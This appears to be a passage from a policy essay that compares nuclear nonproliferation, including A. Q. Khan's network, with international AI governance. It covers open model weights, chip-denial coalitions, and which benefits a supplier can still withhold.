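Nuclear technology also spread against its suppliers' wishes. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch firm that did research for a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and helped build the plant that enriched uranium for the country's bombs. From the late 1980s his network sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It also gave Libya warhead drawings.

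The buyers still had years of industrial work to do. Iran obtained its first centrifuge designs and parts in 1987 but did not announce until 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level used in reactors. Libya began buying on a large scale in the late 1990s. It had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, two months after Western governments intercepted a ship bringing it centrifuge parts.

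Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that large movements of reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are relatively easy to notice, whereas little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Khan's network operated for well over a decade before governments broke it up, so such transfers are harder to notice than they suggest. Their main point is still sound, because publishing a model's weights is like handing over a finished enrichment plant, with the hardest part already done. Someone who has only a stolen centrifuge drawing, or a published paper on how to train a model, still has to do most of the work.

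The difference is smaller for a government that wants AI across its whole economy. One server can run a few agents, but serving millions of people takes large data centres. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing company Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. A country that has the weights but not enough chips could build a dangerous agent long before it could give most of its citizens the benefits of AI.

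### Benefits a supplier can still withhold

| Benefit | Can suppliers withhold it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published models | No | Anyone may already have a copy |
| Finished results, such as drug designs and proofs | Only until someone shares them | Copies cost almost nothing |
| Access to the newest closed models | Yes | Open models catch up within months |
| Computing on a large scale | Mostly | Smuggling, rented chips and Chinese production |
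| Upkeep | Yes, if the customer relies on one supplier | A rival may take over |
| Certification | Yes | It matters only if buyers or regulators require it |
| Access to markets | Yes | It also costs the country that closes its market |

Some of the AI benefits that would do the most good in poor countries are among the hardest to control. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, with no signal. Because the model runs offline, the farmers don't need a data centre to use it, and no supplier could switch it off.

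Upkeep is closer to reactor fuel, because the recipient needs a continuing supply. Chips wear out and become obsolete, software needs security fixes, and a company that uses AI wants the next model as well as the present one. O'Keefe suggests building local data centres for running models as one form of benefit. A recipient that left the agreement could keep the building and the chips, but it would lose replacements and technical help. A short-term contract for computing in another country would give the supplier more control, but it would also make the recipient more anxious about being cut off.

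Verified AI depends on certification, which suppliers can only partly control. If a supplier publishes a program with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, anyone can run the program and check the proof. But a government can still decide whether its hospitals or banks may use the program. Countries outside the bargain might have sound software but be unable to sell services based on it to members. That could be a significant loss for an exporting country, but it would matter much less to a military programme with no customers abroad.

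Suppliers should not want to withhold every benefit. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States shared permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. A similar safety device for AI would protect everyone from a rival's accidents, so withholding it from countries that refused the bargain would make those countries more dangerous.

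### Whether denial would deepen the rivalry

Hatz and her co-author warn that restricting access to chips risks repeating the dynamics of the Cold War by deepening geopolitical divides, provoking an AI arms race and making the world less stable. A government that could not buy chips might come to see AI as a matter of national survival, spend more on its own industry and become less willing to admit inspectors. Hatz and her co-author would rather focus on preventing dangerous AI abilities, through agreements such as the if-then commitments they propose.

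The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling chips could halt superintelligence development even if some countries stayed out. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make the most advanced hardware, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. Members would get supervised computing power for useful applications, with technical help for poorer countries, and could ban imports of AI services from outside the coalition. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters.

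The team acknowledges that researchers could move to countries outside the coalition, and that companies there could undercut members that had to pay for safety. Better algorithms might also eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, though the team thinks this would take a country with little computing power many years. That estimate may be too optimistic if outsiders can build on published models.

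This is a good answer about small holdouts, but it assumes that China has already joined. It therefore does not address the warning from Hatz and her co-author, who are most concerned about one great power denying chips to another. If China stayed out, it could offer models and eventually chips to anyone the coalition refused, much as the Soviet Union supplied India after Canada stopped. PRCP (2024), a Prague research centre, argues in a policy brief that exclusive supplier clubs cannot work in isolation and need a broader political agreement like the NPT's grand bargain.

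Withholding chips could therefore help the United States and China bring smaller countries into an agreement, but it is much less likely to persuade China to make one. Delay would weaken this leverage in both cases because, as the MIRI team points out, progress in algorithms and hardware makes rogue development harder to prevent.
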